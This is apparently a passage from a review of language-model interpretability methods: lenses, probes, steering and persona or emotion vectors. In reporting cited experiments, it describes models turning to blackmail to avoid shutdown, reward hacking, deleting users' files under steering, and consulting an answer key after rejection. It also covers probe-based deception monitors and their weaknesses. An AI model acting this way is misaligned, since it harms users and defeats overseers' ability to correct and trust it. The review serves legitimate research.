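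J-lens vectors can also be combined to represent broader concepts. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) averaged the vectors for words expressing doubt and subtracted the average for words expressing certainty. This gave them directions for several kinds of uncertainty without labelled examples, and steering along these directions made models hesitate even on simple questions.

### How much better is it than the logit lens?

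The J-lens recovered more of the intermediate concepts than the logit lens or the tuned lens on all six of Gurnee and colleagues' prompt sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step questions and passages that evoke an unnamed concept, and substantial for multilingual prompts, arithmetic, rhyming and misspelled words. On the question whose intermediate step is "Mars", the J-lens showed "color" in layers where the logit lens gave only fragments. The logit lens did worst on a protein sequence and a face drawn in text characters, where its readings were mostly noise at every depth.

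The scoring counted a concept as recovered if it ranked high enough at any layer. This favours a lens whose readings change from layer to layer over one whose readings stay the same, so the tuned lens's score is probably somewhat too low.

The J-lens also did better in causal tests. On multi-step questions, ablating its direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as ablating the logit or tuned lens direction. Some of this advantage is built in, because the method selects directions by their effect on the output. The swaps are a harder test, because the model has to give the particular answer that follows from the new concept. J-lens swaps produced that answer substantially more often at all three model sizes tested. The older lenses still had about half the effect in the ablation test, which is more than Barez and colleagues suggest when they call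 them largely useless for interventions.

The J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token through most of the model. Gurnee and colleagues consider this desirable, since they want the lens to show intermediate steps. A test that scores lenses by how early they show the final answer will therefore favour the wrong lens for studying those steps.

Most of the J-lens's advantage comes from a fairly narrow band of layers, between about 38% and 58% of the way through Sonnet 4.5, where it starts to show intermediate concepts that the logit lens mostly misses. In the first third of the model, none of the lenses gives meaningful readings. From about 62% onwards, the J-lens and logit lens readings converge, and in the last few layers they are the same. Gurnee and colleagues say that the logit lens captures "much of the workspace-like structure" that the J-lens finds, though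 less reliably. Someone who has only used the logit lens on later layers has probably not missed much.

Other groups have also found that the J-lens outperforms the logit lens. *The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, ran the six prompt sets on a model with 0.8 billion parameters. On multi-step questions, the J-lens scored 0.530 and the logit lens 0.262, where 1 is perfect. The J-lens also scored higher on rhymes, but both scores were below 0.04, so the difference means very little.

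Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, tested whether researchers can use the lens to decide where to look. They had two open models navigate small mazes and used the J-lens to find the tokens where words about direction scored highest. They then applied a probe, trained on random tokens, that predicts the next move. In GPT-OSS-20B, the probe was 75.1% accurate at tokens chosen with the J-lens, 69.8% at those chosen with the logit lens and 65.5% at random ones. (The comparison used a layer chosen with the J-lens, which may have favored the J-lens.) But the J-lens's top-scoring direction was right only 26.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The lens therefore helped locate information about the next move but was almost useless for identifying the move.

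### What it costs

For each prompt, fitting a J-lens takes one forward pass and then one backward pass per dimension of the residual stream. A backward pass is the calculation that training uses to work out slopes, and it covers every layer and position at once. With 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 prompts, that is about 4.1 million backward passes, which researchers run in batches.

Far fewer prompts may be enough. On Sonnet 4.5, a J-lens fitted to 10 prompts already beat both older lenses, and going up to 1,000 brought only modest gains. Other choices made little difference, though two are worth knowing about:

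- The default lens for Sonnet 4.5 computes slopes up to the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes made the readings noisier.
- Holding the attention pattern fixed, so that a nudge can change what attention moves but not where it looks, can make the directions more effective in ablations.

Gurnee and colleagues also saw no meaningful improvement from restricting the kind of text used to fit the lens. The choice of text can still affect the output, since lenses fitted to English and to Chinese can show the same concept in different languages.

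People have fitted lenses even to very large models, despite the computation required. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* is a lens for a model with about 950 billion parameters, fitted on 250 prompts. Collections such as *Jacobian Lens* offer already fitted lenses for many open models. Once a lens is fitted, reading an activation takes one extra matrix multiplication. Monitoring a short list of words takes even less computation, since it needs only the J-lens vectors for those words. *Anthropic's J-lens*, an engineer's analysis of running costs, found that this adds almost nothing to the cost of generating text.

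### Words longer than one token

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can't directly show a concept whose name takes several tokens. When Claude was considering blackmail in a test, the lens showed "black" and "ext", and on a question about photosynthesis it showed "phot". A researcher can often guess the word, but an automated search for "blackmail" would miss it. Swaps fail too, because the fragment "tch" isn't enough to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven.

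Gurnee and colleagues propose a template lens for such words. Claude writes short passages that lead up to a given word without using it, and the researchers average the model's activations at the end of those passages. They subtract the average for other words and rescale the result to correct for correlations between dimensions. With about 12,700 words, the template lens worked roughly equally well for concepts of one to four tokens, while the J-lens did much worse as concepts got longer.

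The template lens is a form of regression and, like the tuned lens, it sometimes jumps ahead to the answer in early layers. This is decent evidence that fitting a lens to what the model outputs next causes the problem, since the two methods have little else in common.

### The early layers

The J-lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. Either those layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or they contain such content and the lens fails to find it. Yan and colleagues favour the second explanation. In Qwen3-8B, they measured the error from treating the later layers as linear and the error from the non-Gaussian shape of the activations. Both errors were larger for layers further from the output.

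A post titled *R-lens* tries to reduce these errors by changing the backward pass. It treats the scaling factor in each normalisation as a constant, and it replaces some slopes inside the MLPs with the ratio of output to input. For example, many models use a function there called SiLU, which multiplies its input $z$ by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on $z$. At $z$ = −2 the multiplier is 0.119, so the output is −0.238. A small increase in $z$ makes the output slightly more negative, and the true slope is −0.091, but the R-lens uses the ratio, 0.119. It also halves the slopes where the model multiplies two signals, to avoid counting their product twice. The result is no longer a true derivative, but errors build up less over many layers.

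The R-lens recovered more intermediate concepts than the J-lens on all but the smallest models tested, where it had no advantage. Its lead grew with model size, up to DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion parameters). In one example, the R-lens showed "basketball" at "Jordan" from layer 4, while the J-lens showed it from layer 20. At "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, where the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th.

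Earlier readings aren't necessarily better, as the tuned lens shows, so the post also tested whether the directions affect the model's answers. On 30 multi-step questions, ablating the intermediate concept's R-lens direction in the first half of the layers usually reduced accuracy much more than ablating its J-lens direction. The post concludes that early layers clearly contain verbalizable content. That may be right, but accuracy would also fall if the ablation removed information that the model only later uses to work out "Mars".

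Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey's J++-lens uses the same kind of modified backward pass and also changes the averaging. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes the procedure. It sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters of similar ones, averages the slopes within each cluster, and combines the eight matrices with weights:

$$J^{++}_\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\,J_{\ell,i}.$$

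The weights are chosen so that the lens shows the intermediate step on questions where that step is known. For example, the intermediate step for "How many chambers does the organ that pumps blood have?" is "heart". Clusters that give incoherent readings get small or negative weights. Unlike the J-lens, the J++-lens therefore needs labelled examples, and good results on similar questions would be weak evidence that the J++-lens is better in general.

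The test in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* is fairer because it is unrelated to those questions. The researchers trained hidden behaviours into Qwen3.5-4B, found the directions that training had changed most in the model's weights, and decoded them with each lens. For a model that brings up whales in response to a trigger, the best whale-related word ranked 28th overall with the logit lens, 43rd with the J-lens and 1st with the J++-lens. The J++-lens beat the logit lens in all 12 settings and the J-lens in 11. The plain J-lens often improved the ranking within single layers but rarely the overall one, because it also promoted the same unrelated words in many layers. When the researchers decoded differences in activations instead of weights, both newer lenses gave mixed results. The experiment doesn't show how much of the J++-lens's improvement comes from the clusters and how much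 from the modified backward pass.

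## What does a successful probe prove?

The lenses can only show words from the model's vocabulary. To find out whether an activation carries other information, such as a city's latitude or whether a sentence is true, researchers usually train a probe on labelled examples. The labels make the result harder to interpret, because the probe's accuracy may partly reflect what it learned from them.

### How to build a probe

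*What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical method to detect concepts such as ambition in Llama-3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers. The researchers first had another language model write thousands of pairs of short texts, with the same sentence structure within each pair. In one pair, Jake aims to reach a million followers this year, while Sarah needs the followers to see something. Only the first text expresses ambition. The structures have to match because a probe will use any difference between the two sets of texts, including length or style.

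They then ran every text through the model and saved one activation per text at each layer, either at the last token or averaged over all tokens. They used 70% of the examples for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for the final test. At each layer, the probe consists of a weight vector $w$ and a number $b$, called the bias:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Here $x$ is the activation and $p$ is the probability that the text expresses the concept. Logistic regression, the usual training method, adjusts $w$ and $b$ to fit the labels and leaves the language model unchanged. With last-token activations, test accuracy was well above chance (50%) at every layer, but not with the token embeddings that enter the first layer.

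A probe may fail because it was applied to the wrong token, and the choice of token can matter more than the choice of layer. In the maze experiment by Dimofte and colleagues, accuracy on GPT-OSS-20B barely changed between layers 11 and 20, but at every layer probes were 12 to 16 percentage points more accurate on tokens selected with the J-lens than on random ones.

### The best detector is not the concept's direction

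One can also get $w$ without optimisation, by subtracting the mean activation of one class from that of the other. This difference of class means usually points in a different direction from the logistic regression weights.

Suppose activations have two numbers. True statements average (0.5, 0) and false ones average (−0.5, 0), so the class means differ by (1, 0). Within each class, both numbers have a variance of 1 and tend to rise and fall together, with the covariance matrix

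$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prove that for Gaussian classes with the same covariance and unlimited data, logistic regression finds the direction

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}) \propto (1, -0.8).$$

The second number has the same average for true and false statements, but it indicates whether noise has raised or lowered the first. For the activation (−0.2, −1), the difference of means uses only the −0.2 and classifies the statement as false. But the second number is 1 below its average, so the first is probably about 0.8 too low. Adding 0.8 gives 0.6, and logistic regression classifies the statement as true, with a probability of 84%.

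Along (1, 0), the class means are 1 apart and each class has a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold halfway between the means classifies 69% of examples correctly. Along (1, −0.8), the means are still 1 apart, but the variance is 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36. The standard deviation falls to 0.6, which raises accuracy to 80%.

So the best detector differs from the direction along which the concept varies. If a researcher tried to change the concept inside the model by adding a multiple of (1, −0.8), this would also change the second number, which has nothing to do with truth. Marks and Tegmark compared difference of means with logistic regression by shifting activations to make Llama-2 models treat false statements as true. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference of means (computed from statements about cities) closed 77% of the gap between the model's answers for false and true statements.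 Logistic regression closed 13%, although the two were about equally accurate as classifiers. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 58% and 55%, so the choice doesn't always make much difference.

### How a probe can succeed too easily

Suppose a researcher saves 50 activations of 4,096 numbers each and labels each one +1 or −1 by flipping a coin. A probe that fits every label exactly has to satisfy 50 equations,

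$$w \cdot x_i = y_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, 50,$$

with 4,096 unknowns. If the points are in general position, so that no activation is a weighted sum of the others, a solution exists for every possible labelling. The probe will be 100% accurate on the training examples and about 50% accurate on new ones. In two dimensions, a line can split three points in any way we like unless they all lie on one line, but it can't always do this for four. In 4,096 dimensions, a plane can do it for up to 4,097 points. Training accuracy on a small dataset therefore proves nothing.

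Researchers still use small training sets. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained each 2,049-parameter probe on 64 texts and compared the probes' directions. Recognising that directions from so few texts could be noisy, Reblitz-Richardson resampled the training pairs with replacement 200 times, retrained the probe each time, and counted a direction as stable if its average cosine with the original was above 0.8. This check is fairly weak because each resample contains about 63% of the original pairs, and that overlap alone would give a cosine of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 if the activations were all at right angles and the labels were random.

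Testing a probe on held-out examples can show that it has only memorised random labels, but it doesn't rule out every shortcut. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied probes that predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Most words in a new sentence also occur in the training sentences, so a probe could do well by identifying each word and predicting its usual part of speech.

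"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" uses a control task to measure how much a probe can rely on memorisation. Each word in the vocabulary is randomly assigned one of 45 tags and keeps it in every sentence, so "the" might always be tagged as a verb. A probe can only do well on this task by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

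| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large nonlinear one can memorise nearly the whole control task, and even the linear one memorises a lot of it. Judging by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

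*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. In a control task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, so the best possible model only memorises each word's label. This criticism is fair, because selectivity measures how much a probe can memorise, not how much linguistic structure the language model has computed.

Researchers still use control tasks and now design them around the shortcut that worries them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. The score was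 AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Probes trained on the real labels scored higher than this control by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position.

### Information the model does not use

Even a selective probe shows only that information is decodable. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed the information to test whether the model uses it. They studied BERT, a 2018 model that predicts words from the context on both sides. They trained a linear classifier for a property, removed the directions it relied on from BERT's final activations, and trained another classifier on what was left. They repeated this until no classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label, then had BERT predict words from the reduced activations. For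 comparison, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, intact | Property removed | Random directions removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech (45 types) | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

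In one study, a probe found phrase boundaries with 83% to 85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for always guessing the most common label. Yet removing the phrase-boundary information from the activations didn't hurt word prediction at all. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had essentially no correlation with how much removing a property hurt word prediction, though six is a very small sample. The damage from a removal also needs to be compared with a random control. Removing the finer part-of-speech labels took out 585 directions, and removing 585 random directions would have done nearly half as much damage.

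This test may understate how much BERT uses phrase boundaries. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used them, which a test that changes only the final activations would miss. BERT could also see the word it was predicting. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing the boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than half a point. So BERT probably does use phrase boundaries a little when it has to guess a missing word.

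In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in Gemma-2-2B. They traced which internal features raised a toxicity probe's score and which raised the score of the next token. Removing the features that mattered only to the probe cut its average score from 103 to 41 and never changed the next token. Removing the features that mattered only to the next token changed that token every time and hardly affected the probe.

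Palit and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the model represents concepts and produces output with separate mechanisms, because they chose the first group of features for having no part in the next token's score. Removing the features that both groups shared lowered the probe's score by 66 and changed the next token in 38% of cases, so the two mechanisms overlap substantially. A model may also need to detect toxicity for text it writes after the next token.

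### A map of the world?

Later work has changed how we should read some of the best-known probing results from 2022 and 2023. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran names through Llama-2 models, including those of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures. They fitted linear regressions to predict each place's latitude and longitude, or the year each person died, from the activation at the last token of the name. They scored each probe on names it hadn't seen, using R², the share of the variation that the probe predicts.

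For the largest model, R² was 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for historical figures, but only 0.36 for places within New York City. Nonlinear probes did barely better. Gurnee and Tegmark took the results as evidence that models learn the basic ingredients of a world model.

They also pointed out that a latitude probe can succeed even if the model doesn't represent latitude. Suppose the model has one direction for "in France", another for "in Japan", and nothing else about location. The probe can give the first a weight of 46 and the second a weight of 36, so that it predicts the latitude of the country's centre for every place in that country. R² will be high, but the probe learned those latitudes from its training labels, not from the model.

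To test whether the model has its own coordinates, Gurnee and Tegmark held out one country at a time from the probes' training data. The ranking error, which is 0.5 for random predictions, rose from 0.07 to 0.16 for the largest model. The probes tended to put the held-out country in the right direction relative to the others, but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates.

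In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the analysis with static word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear near. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name, without running the name through a network, gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Llama-2 did much better, mostly by putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within a country or century, every method ordered the items poorly.

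Static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish people or places with the same name, matched Llama-2-7B on year of death and the smaller Pythia-2.8B on places. Static vectors also did well at detecting pain in sentences and unnamed emotions in stories, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.88. Other researchers had used probes for pain and unnamed emotions as evidence about models' internal states.

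These results don't show that Llama-2 lacks a map, only that a high R² isn't good evidence for one. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring every probe against a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is the most that anyone could predict from the full input:

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}.$$

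Garg tested this on small transformers that combine the results of several studies into one estimate. On a new kind of data, a probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data contained less information, not because the model's representation got worse. The floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09 and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, so $U$ rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82.

For world places, Llama-2-70B's score of 0.91 would give a $U$ of about 0.78, assuming a floor of 0.59 and a ceiling of 1. This is rough because the static vectors didn't cover every name, but the model seems to add a lot to simple word associations. It's unclear whether the model adds a map or just better knowledge of which country each place is in.

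### The Othello board

The board game Othello allows a cleaner test because a short program can compute the right answer. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on lists of moves from 20 million random games. The model never saw a board or the rules, but 99.99% of its top predictions were legal moves. They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty.

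Linear probes did badly, with errors above 20% at every layer, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes had errors as low as 1.7%, compared with more than 25% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the labels had caused the linear probe's low accuracy. With black and white labels, the probe reached only 75%. It reached 99.6% when they relabelled each occupied square as "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it was.

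We can see why by writing +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A square is black when the product of the two numbers is +1. A linear probe can add these numbers but can't multiply them, so it can't recover the colour even if both numbers are in the activation. It can still tell empty squares from occupied ones. About 53% of squares are empty, so getting those right and guessing the colour of the rest would give about 76% accuracy, close to what the linear probe achieved.

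A linear probe may therefore fail only because the researcher chose the wrong variable. The nonlinear probe was accurate but did not reveal the simpler description, because it could do the multiplication itself. Nanda and colleagues also showed that the model uses its representation of the board. When they added the "mine" or "yours" direction to flip a square, the model's predicted moves mostly matched the altered board.

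This result has held up better than the one about maps. *MetaOthello* (2026) found the same linear code in models trained on variants of the game. But the model doesn't depend entirely on its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game it often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) cites later evidence that the representation is fragile, especially for different boards that allow the same next moves. That makes sense, because training to predict legal moves puts little direct pressure on the model to distinguish such boards.

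### Does a truth probe detect truth?

There is no comparable program for deciding whether a model treats a statement as true. Early truth probes often failed on sentences containing "not". A probe trained on sentences like "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" may detect that Tokyo and Japan are closely associated, and adding "not" reverses the truth of the sentence without changing the association.

Marks and Tegmark therefore trained probes on one kind of simple statement and tested them on others. In the two larger Llama-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. Training on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements helped, probably because it kept the probes from relying on features that correlate with truth in only one of the two.

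A further check tested whether the probes were just detecting likely text. In negated statements about Spanish words, truth had a correlation of −0.89 with the probability the model gave the text. Probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets like this one, so likelihood can't explain the truth probes' success.

The causal evidence is less clear. In the 13-billion-parameter model, intervening with the difference of means between likely and unlikely text closed 70% of the gap between answers for false and true statements, almost as much as the direction from the city statements. Marks and Tegmark could not explain why a direction that classifies truth so poorly had such a large effect. All their statements were also uncontroversial, so the probes might detect common beliefs rather than truth.

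### Probes as monitors

Much of the current interest in probes comes from their use as monitors, for example to detect deception or requests for help with cyberattacks. A monitor only needs to give the right warning on new data, even if it doesn't show how the model represents a concept. Probes also take very little compute. A linear probe on Llama-3-8B takes 4,096 multiplications per token, on activations the model computes anyway. Abdelwahab and colleagues applied their probes to 32-sentence stories in which only two sentences expressed the concept. In their example, the ambition probe's output rose above 0.5 when ambition appeared and fell again afterwards.

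A monitor has to combine thousands of such scores into one decision. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) averaged the scores over the response in their work on deception, according to Dimofte and colleagues. Kramár and colleagues (2026), who built probes for Google's Gemini models, used methods that weight some tokens more heavily or rely on the highest scores.

Averaging token scores and taking their maximum both have problems with long texts. Suppose 20 tokens in a response of 1,000 score 0.9 and the rest score 0.05. The average is 0.067, close to the 0.05 of a harmless response. Taking the maximum would catch this response. But if each harmless token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring that high, independently of the others, the maximum would wrongly flag about 10% of harmless responses with 100 tokens and about 63% of those with 1,000. A threshold chosen on short texts can therefore fail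 badly on long ones.

Even a low rate of false alarms can be a problem when real cases are rare. If 100 out of a million requests are harmful, a probe that catches 95% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones will catch 95 harmful requests and raise about 10,000 false alarms. The probe could still be useful as a first filter to select requests for a slower, more accurate check.

A probe's accuracy can also drop when it is applied to different tokens in the same kind of text. In the maze experiment, a linear probe trained on tokens chosen with the J-lens was 80% accurate on tokens of that kind but 61% accurate on random ones. The probe trained on random tokens did better there. A monitor that has to work on every token should probably be trained on a broad sample of tokens.

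Deception probes have an additional problem with their labels. Researchers can tell a model to lie and record its activations, but a probe trained on them may detect the instruction to lie rather than the deception. Testing the probe on new examples of instructed lying wouldn't reveal this. A better test would use cases where the model deceived someone without being told to, and where researchers can independently confirm that it did.

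## How is a direction shown to matter to the model?

A probe can give reliable warnings even if the model doesn't use the direction the probe reads. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers intervene on the direction by steering, ablation or patching.

The direction usually comes from contrasting prompts. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) uses only two prompts, subtracting one's activation from the other's at a chosen layer and scaling the result. Two prompts also differ in ways unrelated to the concept, so later studies often average over many examples of each kind, which gives the difference of class means described above.

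A large difference between the two kinds of example doesn't mean the direction will steer well. Across the 50 behaviours in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the size of the difference explained only 0.2% of the variation in how strongly steered answers showed the behaviour.

### What steering, ablation and patching can establish

For an activation $h$ and a direction $v$ of length 1, the three interventions are

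$$\text{steering: } h + \alpha v$$
$$\text{ablation: } h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$
$$\text{patching: } h + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h)\,v.$$

Take $v$ = (0.6, 0.8) and $h$ = (3, 1), which has a reading of 2.6 along $v$. Steering with $\alpha$ = 2 gives (4.2, 2.6) and raises the reading to 4.6. Ablation gives (1.44, −1.08), with a reading of 0. If the activation from another input has a reading of −1, patching gives (0.84, −1.88), which has the same reading of −1. (The J-lens swap is similar, but it exchanges two readings within one activation.)

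Steering tests sufficiency, meaning whether pushing activations along $v$ is enough to cause a behaviour. A positive result shows this only for the layer, strength and prompts tested. The model may normally produce the behaviour in some other way, and the push may create activations that no text would produce.

Ablation tests whether the model needs something along $v$. If the behaviour stops when the reading is set to 0, it does. But if the reading is close to 10 on every ordinary input, 0 is an abnormal value and setting the reading to it is a large change. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2025), Makelov, Lange and Nanda therefore use the average value instead of 0 to measure necessity. The average keeps what all the prompts share, such as grammar, and removes what distinguishes them.

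Patching tests whether $v$ carries one particular difference. If two prompts differ only in the landmark they mention, and patching along $v$ changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", then $v$ appears to carry that difference at the patched layer and position. Patching along $v$ may have no effect in other sentences about Paris.

### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions for character traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extract them from OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released versions from throughout its training. For each trait, the model answers 20 questions under five instructions that encourage the trait, and does the same under instructions that suppress it. A second model scores every answer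 from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers keep only answers that pass on both. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations over the two sets of answers.

They then steered the model on 20 different, neutral questions, with 10 answers to each. The vectors worked after only 0.22% of training, and vectors from those early versions of the model also steered the finished assistant. They used random and shuffled vectors as controls and checked the scores against human ratings and a second judge. They also found qualitatively similar results in Apertus-8B.

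This is good evidence that the vectors can cause the traits, but steering is a weak test of which vector is right, because quite different vectors can work. The earliest vectors worked even though their cosine with the final ones was only about 0.3, which means about 91% (1 − 0.3²) of their squared length lay outside the final direction. The vectors may also partly represent the instruction to show the trait. Attention can carry the information that the model was told to be evil into the answer tokens, and adding that information to a neutral prompt would presumably make the answers evil too. However, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that other ways of eliciting a trait also gave working vectors, each capturing a somewhat different side of it.

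How much steering can achieve depends on the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested steering on 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The strongest steering raised scores for general traits, such as sarcasm, by an average of 21.4 points out of 100 in Qwen3-8B and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b. Scores for traits of a good agent, such as resourcefulness, rose by only 3.8 and 2.4 points, but the models already scored at least 70 on all nine of those traits without steering, which left less room for improvement. Subtracting the steering vectors would be a better test of whether they matter.

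A failure to extract a vector doesn't show that the model has none. For example, gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil answers, so there was nothing to average. Zeng and colleagues extracted the vector from a fine-tuned version of the model, and it worked in the original.

### Emotion vectors and blackmail

Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) built directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hollowell (2026) describes their method in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*. For each emotion, Claude wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, 205,200 stories in total. Sofroniew and colleagues took activations from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, averaged them for each emotion from the 50th token of each story onwards, and subtracted the average over all emotions. Every emotion has the same topics, so the subtraction cancels most of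 the effect of topic. They also recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, found enough of the main directions of variation to explain half the variance, and removed those directions from every emotion vector.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering towards desperation raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72% in a test where an agent could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. It also raised the rate of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, from 5% to 70%. Jhaveri and colleagues argue that steering changed neither the model's goals nor its grasp of the situation, so an internal state must affect behaviour in its own right. This conclusion seems premature, because steering towards desperation might also make the model treat shutdown as more certain, which would change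 its grasp of the situation.

Hollowell repeated the extraction on Gemma 2 27B, an open model without assistant training, and found a similar arrangement of emotions. Hollowell did not steer the model, so the result is evidence that the directions exist in a second model, but not that they affect its behaviour.

Experiments with a pain direction show why steering results need to be compared with the effects of other directions. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), Tagliabue, Dung and Berg gave models a choice between buttons, some of which did harm, such as deleting a user's files. Jhaveri and colleagues report that pain steering raised harmful choices from 0–4% to 25–75%. Random directions of the same length also raised them, to 8–19%, so part of the increase probably comes from steering in any direction. A fear direction had no more effect than the random ones (3–16%). Pain steering left the 32-billion-parameter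 model's recall of facts almost unchanged: on a test of 100 questions, 138 of its 200 answers were correct under pain steering, 137 without steering and 138 under a random direction.

Sadness is closer to pain than fear is. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, gave Qwen2.5-32B a choice between deleting the user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp. The model deleted the photographs in 80–83% of trials under pain steering and in 16–29% under sadness steering. The effect is therefore fairly specific, but "pain" may be the wrong name for the direction. Ferrara found no words for physical pain in 160 steered completions of "I feel:". At moderate strength, nine of ten completions under the pain direction contained words such as "guilty" or "worthless".

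Steering can also produce behaviour that doesn't occur without it. Tagliabue and colleagues used 140 conversations in which a user insulted, dismissed or gaslit the model. The pain direction became active, but the model chose the purely harmful button in none of 560 trials. The direction may influence milder behaviour at its natural strength, or it may affect behaviour only when steering makes it stronger than ordinary text does.

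### A welfare axis

In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov trained models by reward and punishment to move through a maze built from symbols with no emotional meaning. They extracted one vector for moves that led to reward and another for moves that led to punishment. Outside the maze, steering with the punishment vector produced negative self-reports, refusals, uncertainty and excessive backtracking. Steering with the reward vector had the opposite effects. The results held across model families and largely persisted when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with ordinary training on examples.

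The same vectors also worked in models that had never seen the maze. Han and colleagues conclude that training used an existing direction for how well things are going relative to the model's goals, which they call functional welfare. They do not claim that the model experiences anything.

They also found that the two vectors point in nearly opposite directions. They included neutral moves in the comparison because, with only two groups of moves, the vectors would be opposite by definition ($a - b$ is the opposite of $b - a$). Some opposition is still built in with three groups. If the groups were equally far apart, subtracting the average of the other two from each would give vectors with a cosine of −0.5 between any two of them.

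*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) reports a related direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks how likely the model's current approach is to succeed. Steering upwards along this direction suppressed self-correction.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary setbacks have similar effects. When Jhaveri and colleagues repeatedly rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers, without steering, the model became 38 percentage points more likely to look at an answer key. This doesn't show that a welfare direction was responsible. A more direct test would ablate the direction during the rejections and see whether the rule-breaking falls.

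### The subspace illusion

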